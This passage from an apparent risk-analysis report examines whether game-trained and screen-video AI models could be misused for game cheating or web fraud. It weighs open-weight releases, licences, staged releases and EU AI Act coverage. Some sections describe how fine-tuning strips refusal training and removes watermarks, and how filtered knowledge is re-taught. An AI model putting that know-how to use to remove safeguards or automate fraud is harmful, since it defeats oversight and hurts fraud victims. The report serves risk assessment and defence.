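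The version trained only on games is more informative. Its closest result to a desktop test is its 39.1% score on Minecraft's menu tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, a model developed to operate graphical interfaces, scored 36.7% on the same tasks, but both scores varied so much from task to task that the difference means little. The game-only version was also trained on Minecraft, and moving planks around a crafting grid is much easier than finding the right menu in an accounting package.

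Two other findings from *Game-TARS* suggest that game training might even make a model worse at other computer tasks. The model had learned habits that overrode its instructions. It might press the space bar to jump even when told to use the up arrow, because the space bar means "jump" in most games. It also tended to press W, the usual key for walking forward, whatever was on the screen. Either habit would put stray characters in a form. The developers reduced the problem by randomly reassigning keys during training and stating the new meanings in the instructions, so it can probably be fixed.

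They also found that, with limited training in Minecraft, models that used ready-made commands such as "click at this position" did better than models that used small mouse movements and key presses. The keyboard-and-mouse models caught up only after large-scale training. Someone with a few dozen hours of office recordings might therefore do better with an ordinary language-based agent than with a game model.

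*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), also from ByteDance, came even closer to a direct test but did not report one. Its developers took a model that could already operate interfaces and trained separate copies for web research, general web tasks and small browser games. They then combined the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The combined model scored 47.5% on OSWorld and averaged about 60% of human performance over 15 games. The report does not give a desktop score for the copy trained on games. Comparing that copy with the starting model would have shown whether playing games improves desktop work, harms it or has no effect.

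The same report has some evidence that desktop skill and game skill are distinct. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computer-use agents of the time averaged only 25% and 22% of human performance on the 15 games, although OpenAI's agent did nearly as well on OSWorld as the ByteDance model. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) is more optimistic about transfer, but from computer use to other tasks rather than from games to computer use. Its researchers had two Gemini models control tasks for robots and similar systems through a screen, keyboard and mouse. The researchers also built the software for each task, which accounts for some of the models' performance, and success on these tasks would not show that a game-playing model can do office work.

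### Measuring the training data saved

Someone with enough recordings of an insurer's website could train a model to use it from scratch. A model trained on gameplay matters to the extent that it reduces the number of recordings they need, so measuring how much its skills transfer is more useful than establishing whether they transfer at all.

Let H(q) be the hours of desktop recordings that a model needs to complete a share q of a set of desktop tasks. The share of desktop data saved by starting from a game model is

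S(q) = 1 − H_game(q) / H_other(q)

where H_other is the figure for a different starting point. Two alternatives matter: an untrained model and an open vision-language model. Suppose that completing half the tasks takes 400 hours from scratch, 200 hours from the game model and 100 hours from the vision-language model. Against training from scratch, the game model saves 50%. Against the vision-language model, the saving is −100%, meaning that the game model needs twice as much data. A sensible fraudster would ignore the game model, and the 50% would be irrelevant to the risk.

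None of the transfer results above can be converted directly into this measure, because they compare success after the same amount of data, while S compares the amount of data needed for the same success. The two comparisons can give very different figures. Suppose that desktop tasks followed the scaling rule that Yue and colleagues found for games, with its exponent of 0.23. If a game model started with the removable part of the loss 10% lower, a model without the game training would need 0.9^(−1/0.23), or about 1.6, times as much data to catch up, so the game training would save more than a third of the data. Nobody has measured this exponent for desktop tasks, and lower loss does not always mean better performance, so the example only shows that small gains should not be dismissed.

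An experiment to measure S could use InternVL3-1B, because Choi and colleagues have already published a game-trained version of it. It would need five starting points:

- the same design with random parameters;
- the open vision-language model as released;
- that model after training on games;
- that model after an equal amount of further training on material with neither games nor desktop software;
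- that model after training on desktop video.

The fourth would address Zhou and colleagues' objection that any extra training might help. The last would show how much a developer gives up by using games. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) offers a template for the last. The researchers trained models on pairs of screens, both to infer the action between them and to predict the screen that follows an action. On desktop tasks, this worked better than fine-tuning alone, and performance rose steadily with the amount of such data.

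The researchers would then fine-tune each starting point on 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 hours of recorded work in harmless mock programs, such as delivery forms and spreadsheets. They would test the resulting models in programs that none of the recordings covered. They would score clicking, typing and finishing the whole task separately, because training on games might reduce the data needed for clicking but not for typing. They should run each combination at least three times with different random starting conditions. They would then plot success against hours of data and find where each curve crosses a given level, such as 50%. The distance between the curves at that level would give S. They should calculate S at several levels of success, since an early lead might disappear with more data.

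The cost would be modest. Testing five starting points with five amounts of data, three times each, would take 75 runs. If computing cost as much per hour of recordings as it did for Choi and colleagues' labelling model, the runs would cost about $20,000. Recording 300 hours at the $20 an hour that Baker and colleagues paid Minecraft players would add $6,000. These figures exclude salaries, the mock programs and the extra training for the last two starting points.

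If 300 hours, which cost $6,000, were enough to train a useful form-filling model, a game model that halved the hours needed would save a fraudster $3,000. If the job took 8,300 hours, the size of Yue and colleagues' collection, halving them would save $83,000, which could decide whether a small group tried it at all.

### The comparison with filtered training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with dangerous text in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological weapons. To find these, they flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those classified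 as harmless.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models were still substantially resistant to learning it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities, and fine-tuning on ordinary text did not restore the missing knowledge.

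A model trained only on games would not necessarily stay bad at office work in the same way, though part of the comparison holds for a model like Open-P2P. Fine-tuning often works quickly because it revives abilities a model already has, and Open-P2P has no hidden ability to read forms. Choi and colleagues' model might have one, because it began as a vision-language model and nobody filtered office software out of that model's training data.

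The comparison with data filtering fails mainly because the two methods leave out different kinds of things. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents. It seems to work badly for general tendencies, and they cite two groups that removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Filling in a form is a combination of many common skills rather than a precise fact or a general tendency, and games teach some of those skills, such as moving a cursor to a target and waiting for the screen to change.

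In an experiment with desktop agents, *OS-Helix* (2026) removed every training example from the nine kinds of application that the OSWorld benchmark covers, which reduced the desktop examples from about 31,000 to 17,000. The paper reports that the agent retained its performance on OSWorld, and considers this consistent with skills transferring between applications. This restriction was much milder than training only on games, because the remaining examples still showed desktop software. But the result suggests that leaving banking websites out of the training data would do little to keep a model from learning to use them if other websites stayed in.

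O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This weakness of filtering would matter more for forms than for biology, because a form puts most of the necessary information on the screen, including what to enter and where. A model that could read would need little prior knowledge of the form.

The cost of replacing the missing data differs even more. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $70 at the price Photoroom paid. They expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle. The fine-tuning dataset they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and producing truly dangerous material would require rare expertise. By contrast, anyone who can fill in a form can record form-filling with a computer and a free program.

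## Whether releasing the weights changes the risk

A fraudster who has recorded a few hundred hours of form-filling still needs a model to train on the recordings. Starting from an existing model is easier than building one. The existing model's developer decides whether to run it on its own servers and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

### What a company controls while it hosts a model

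If Standard Intelligence sold access to FDM-1 over the internet, it could ask each customer for a name, a payment card and a purpose, and limit how many virtual desktops each customer runs at a time. The model works from screen images, so the company would receive images of everything the model did and could log them. If the log showed a customer opening 50 bank accounts under different names, the company could end that customer's access. If many customers did the same, it could withdraw the model.

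Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall existing copies and does not normally see what people do with them. Some oversight is still possible if people run the model through a specialised hosting company, because that company knows which models its customers use and could cooperate with the developer. But most models of this kind are small enough to run on a home computer, where nobody outside the home would see how they are used.

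Hosting a model also gives only partial control over misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. Logging also takes some privacy from honest customers, because a log of screen images would contain their letters, their bank balances and messages from people who never agreed to be logged.

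### What developers have released

Four models show what people can download today.

| | What it does | Parameters | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist-IDM-1B | Labels gameplay video | 0.9 billion | Graphics card with about 8 GB of memory |
| Open-P2P | Plays games by keyboard and mouse | 150 million to 1.2 billion | Consumer graphics card, Windows for live play |
| NitroGen | Plays games by gamepad | 493 million | Runs on older consumer cards after adaptation |
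| p(doom)'s model | Labels video of Mac desktop work | 9 billion | About 18 GB of memory for the weights alone |

The last hardware figure is calculated at two bytes per parameter, so compressing the weights would lower it. The NitroGen file is only about 2 GB. *NitroGen RTX2060 ONNX*, the page for a community version, describes how to speed up the model on a consumer graphics card released in 2019.

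Few people seem to use the labelling models. The open-world-agents page showed 506 downloads in a month, and the p(doom) page showed 12. These counts are a poor measure of risk, because a fraudster needs only one copy.

FDM-1 does not appear to be available. Standard Intelligence's announcement offers no weights, licence or download. In a forum discussion of the announcement, nee1r (2026), who posted for the team, called it a preview. Doolpa (2026), a technology site, reported that the company had not committed to releasing the weights and that a public programming interface was still "coming". FDM-1 has the broadest claimed abilities of the models covered here, and it is the only one whose developer can still decide whether to release the weights.

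### Which kind of release helps a misuser most

An acting model helps a cheater most immediately, because it can play as soon as they install it. According to the instructions in *open p2p*, live play with Open-P2P requires a Windows computer and a program called Recap. For a game the model was not trained on, the cheater also needs recordings, but perhaps not many. *nitrogen sonic3 ft* describes a version of NitroGen that one person adapted to a platform game using 27 minutes of their own play and a single consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. According to the page, the model cannot discover strategies missing from the demonstration. The example is good evidence that adapting a model takes little equipment, but it does not show that the adapted model could farm currency all night.

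A dataset helps people who have the money and skill to train their own model. The recordings behind Open-P2P, for example, are free to download. Data from office work would be more useful to a fraudster. Some exists, including p(doom)'s *AGI-CAST*, which contains more than 600 hours of screen recordings of the group's own researchers. But those recordings show research and programming, so a model would learn little from them about making an insurance claim.

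The labelling models are further from any misuse, because someone who used one would still have to train an acting model. To automate an accounting package, for example, they could first run p(doom)'s labelling model, which covers ordinary desktop work, on tutorial videos. p(doom)'s *IDM Eval Set* also links to code for training and testing a labelling model. To automate a single form, it is simpler to fill it in repeatedly and record the real inputs.

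A recorder adds the least to what people could already do, because programs that capture the screen and log keys are old and common. Choi and colleagues' recorder saves some programming. But a recorder works with any software, including an insurer's website, while Open-P2P and NitroGen only play games. A fraudster would therefore get more from a free recorder and a general open model than from the best game-playing model.

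### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis of marginal risk into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with older tools or with closed models.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with whatever is new.
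6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that search software for security flaws, because attackers had such tools long before and defenders can use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, there were documented victims, and defending against them looked hard.

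Such analyses can become outdated quickly. The first judgement dates from February 2024, and by July 2026 Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) was reporting that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones.

Whether releasing a screen-video model's weights changes the risk also depends on what the release is compared with. The comparison has to include language-based agents such as Qwen3.5-9B, which anyone can download and which already operate ordinary desktops.

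#### Game bots

The people likely to misuse these models are players who want a higher rank and operators who farm in-game currency. Scripts and aimbots already cause the same harm, and game companies counter it with anti-cheat software, server statistics and limits on trading. Open language-based agents are too slow to be good substitutes.

Releasing the weights gives cheaters fast automated play that responds to the screen and moves roughly as people do. It adds little for aiming or for farming along fixed routes, where simpler tools work better. Release matters more for fast games than for slower tasks because Open-P2P has to react almost instantly, so a hosted version would suit only customers close to the servers. The host could also see which game they were playing.

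No documented cheating case involves these models. A video in the announcement by Yue and colleagues shows their model playing with a real person in a Roblox game, so it can run in a live match, but the video doesn't show that it can evade detection. A game company can respond by downloading the model and studying how it plays, and trading limits work whether a person, a script or a model is playing. Releasing the weights seems to add a real but modest risk. That risk would rise if someone showed that a released model could play unattended for hours in a game where scripts fail.

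#### Web fraud

Fraudsters who open accounts in bulk can already use scripts, low-paid workers and open language-based agents. The need for phone numbers and payment cards and the limits on new accounts are bigger obstacles for them than the clicking. Open-P2P and NitroGen are unsuited to filling in forms, so releasing them has added almost nothing to this kind of fraud.

Releasing FDM-1's weights could change the risk, especially if fraudsters paired the model with an open language model to do the planning. Verification codes sent to a phone and limits on each account would still work against the combination.

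The fourth step of the framework cannot be completed for lack of data. In the forum discussion, a reader asked how FDM-1 compared with Fara-7B and other language-based agents on standard tests. The announcement includes neither that comparison nor a figure for how often the model fills in a form correctly. Without those results, outsiders cannot tell how much releasing the weights would add to the risk.

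#### Control without permission

Criminals use open models to break into computers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published on 24 November. Attackers were pairing automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models. The agency saw attacks become faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper, but it saw no new kinds of weakness. The attacks were noisy, and ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

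This is evidence about open models in general. The report describes software that searches for weaknesses and exploits them, and mentions no model that learned from screen video. Still, the evidence makes it likely that criminals would adopt a good open screen-control model if one appeared. The resellers also show that criminals can get access to a model even when it stays on a company's servers.

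If an intruder uses a hosted model to operate a victim's accounting software, the host can see the victim's screen. But changing one bank account looks like ordinary bookkeeping, so the host would probably miss it. Hosting protects better against somebody who opens 50 accounts than against somebody who makes one fraudulent payment.

The insurance clerk who automates claims without permission would gain more from open weights, because the clerk could train a model at home without sending the insurer's documents to an outside company that might ask questions. Open language-based agents already offer the same privacy and can read the claims, so the game models add very little. Releasing FDM-1's weights might add more for programs that need dragging and other continuous movement, such as design software.

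### What defenders and researchers gain

Open weights let game companies and websites train detectors on a model before they encounter it in use. Training on the model itself matters because the detector that Kanervisto and colleagues built made more errors against their learned aimbot when it had been trained only on simpler aimbots. A company that downloads Open-P2P can produce as many training examples as it wants. But cheaters can also keep adjusting their copy until its movements look different, and the company would then have to produce new examples and retrain its detector.

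Releasing the weights also lets outsiders test what developers claim. Choi and colleagues published their model, so others can run the experiment that would show whether game training helps with desktop work. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. But researchers also need the training data to find out whether a model had already seen the game it is tested on. Magne and colleagues released their training data, along with a set of tests and software for connecting a model to commercial games. That software would also save some work for people who want to cheat in games.

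Releasing the weights helps small laboratories because they can start from a trained model and a consumer graphics card. It also helps people with private material on their screens, because they can run the model without sending video of the screen to anyone. For example, a disabled player who needs help with fast mouse movements could run an assistant at home.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further, arguing that closing access, on its own, moves the problem to places that are less visible and less governed. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads easily, rather than to centrifuges, and proposes controlling hardware instead. Hardware controls would do little about game-playing models, since any gaming computer can run them. The argument that closing access moves the problem elsewhere is also weaker for FDM-1. If no open model can do what it does, withholding its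 weights keeps the ability from people who could not build such a model themselves.

### Staged releases and gated downloads

A developer can open access in steps and stop if something goes wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI released the weights after the safety tests were complete. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so the company is describing its own conduct.

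Staged release would suit screen-video models. In the first stage, a developer could let game companies and makers of bot detection record the model's behaviour. Tse and colleagues also recommend judging an open model by what a capable misuser could turn it into, rather than by how it behaves at release. For a model like FDM-1, the developer could fine-tune a copy on mock claim forms and measure how many hours of recordings it needs to become useful to a misuser. This test would cost little compared with training the model. Staged release offers protection only until the last stage, after which the developer cannot take the weights back.

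A gated download requires people to identify themselves and accept terms before they get the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) observes that the developer has to vet each user only once, but that such agreements often do little to prevent unauthorised use or copying. Meta tried to restrict access to its first LLaMA language model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release to show how hard such limits are to enforce. Open-P2P's instructions require users to log in to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, but only to obtain a text component made by Google. Users do not have to explain why they want the game-playing model.

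One developer's restrictions also lose much of their effect when another developer releases an equally capable model without any. This has already happened with game-playing models, since Open-P2P and NitroGen are both public. It has not yet happened with general screen-control models, and the first developer to publish one would weaken the restrictions of all the others.

### Licences that restrict use

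A licence can forbid uses that the developer cannot prevent, but most open models do not have such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, while only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

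Choi and colleagues' labelling model has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which grants everyone broad rights to use, alter and pass on the work, and sets out all the conditions for passing it on. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no legal room for a separate ban on particular uses. Someone who used the model to build a game cheat might break the game's terms, but not the model's licence. Yue and colleagues describe Open-P2P's terms only as "an open license". A proposed edit to elefant-ai's model page lists the licence as MIT, which is just as permissive.

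NitroGen's licence is stricter. NVIDIA, the chipmaker that developed the model, allows only non-commercial research and rules out military, surveillance and biometric uses. Anyone who publishes an altered version must keep the limit on use. NVIDIA's documents are not entirely consistent, since they list gamers among the intended users. The only known risk they list is that the model "may occasionally lose at certain games".

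Not all the adapted versions keep the restriction. *NitroGen RTX2060 ONNX* says that the non-commercial licence still applies, but *nitrogen sonic3 ft* says that its version permits commercial use, which contradicts the original licence. This was probably a mistake, but someone who downloaded only that version could sell a bot in good faith.

Enforcement is uncertain even where the terms are clear. The developer must first discover the misuse. Chae and colleagues also doubt that copyright protects model weights, because it requires a human author. Without copyright, a copyright licence would give the developer little to enforce. Enforcement is also uncertain for licences written specifically to forbid harmful uses of AI. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said that courts have not rigorously tested these licences and that they can create a "false sense of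 security".

Use restrictions in a licence are most likely to deter businesses, and will not stop a fraudster who already breaks criminal law. A company that sold a NitroGen bot under its own name would risk a lawsuit from NVIDIA as well as from the game's publisher.

### Whether safeguards built into the weights last

Someone who has a language model's weights can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that an attacker can have the model generate them. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have done little better. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that leaving material out of the training data has a more lasting effect. However, that approach works poorly for skills as common as filling in a form.

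None of the four released screen-video models has a documented safeguard against misuse. A developer could train one to stop whenever a password box or an online game's login screen appears, but anyone who adapts the model to a new program changes its weights. The person who made the Sonic version of NitroGen retrained about 468 million of its 493 million parameters, without intending to remove a safeguard. Tse and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safeguards, and there is no reason to expect safeguards in screen-video models to be more durable.

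A separate program that monitors the screen and blocks certain pages is easier to build, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. The program would still prevent accidents and stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove it.

A developer could also make a model easy to recognise by training it to include a faint statistical pattern in its mouse movements, and giving game companies and banks the means to detect it. Developers already put similar watermarks into generated text and images, but Tse and colleagues say that users of open models can remove them by fine-tuning the model or changing how it runs. For mouse movements, even adding a little random noise might be enough. The pattern would catch careless users, who may be most of the people cheating in games, but few professional fraudsters.

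### How the EU AI Act treats these models

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is likely to count if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

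Open-P2P falls short on both counts. Its largest version took about 1,120 hours on H100 chips, each of which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision:

1,120 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ operations

That is a twenty-fifth of the threshold, and the model produces only game controls. NitroGen also fails the second part of the test because it outputs only gamepad actions. The two labelling models are harder to classify because they started from vision-language models that may themselves be general-purpose. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies such a model takes on its provider's duties only if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Narrowing a model to labelling video probably does not meet that condition.

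A model that only takes actions, but can take them in any program, is harder to classify. FDM-1 does not write answers, but it can type, and it would perform a very wide range of tasks if it worked as its developer, Standard Intelligence, describes. The company has not published how much computing the training took. If it offered FDM-1 in Europe, regulators might have to decide whether typing into a form counts as generating language. The Act's definition seems broad enough to cover such a model, but the rough test was plainly written with text and images in mind.

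Open-source models are exempt from part of the rules. A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. These duties may be harder to meet for a general-purpose model that learned from millions of hours of other people's videos. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, so NitroGen's restriction to non-commercial research would probably disqualify it. A developer may therefore lose the exemption by restricting use to prevent harm.

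The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Open-P2P would need about 2,500 times as much training compute to reach that threshold. The Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore do not require developers of today's game-playing models to assess the risk of cheating or fraud before publishing them.
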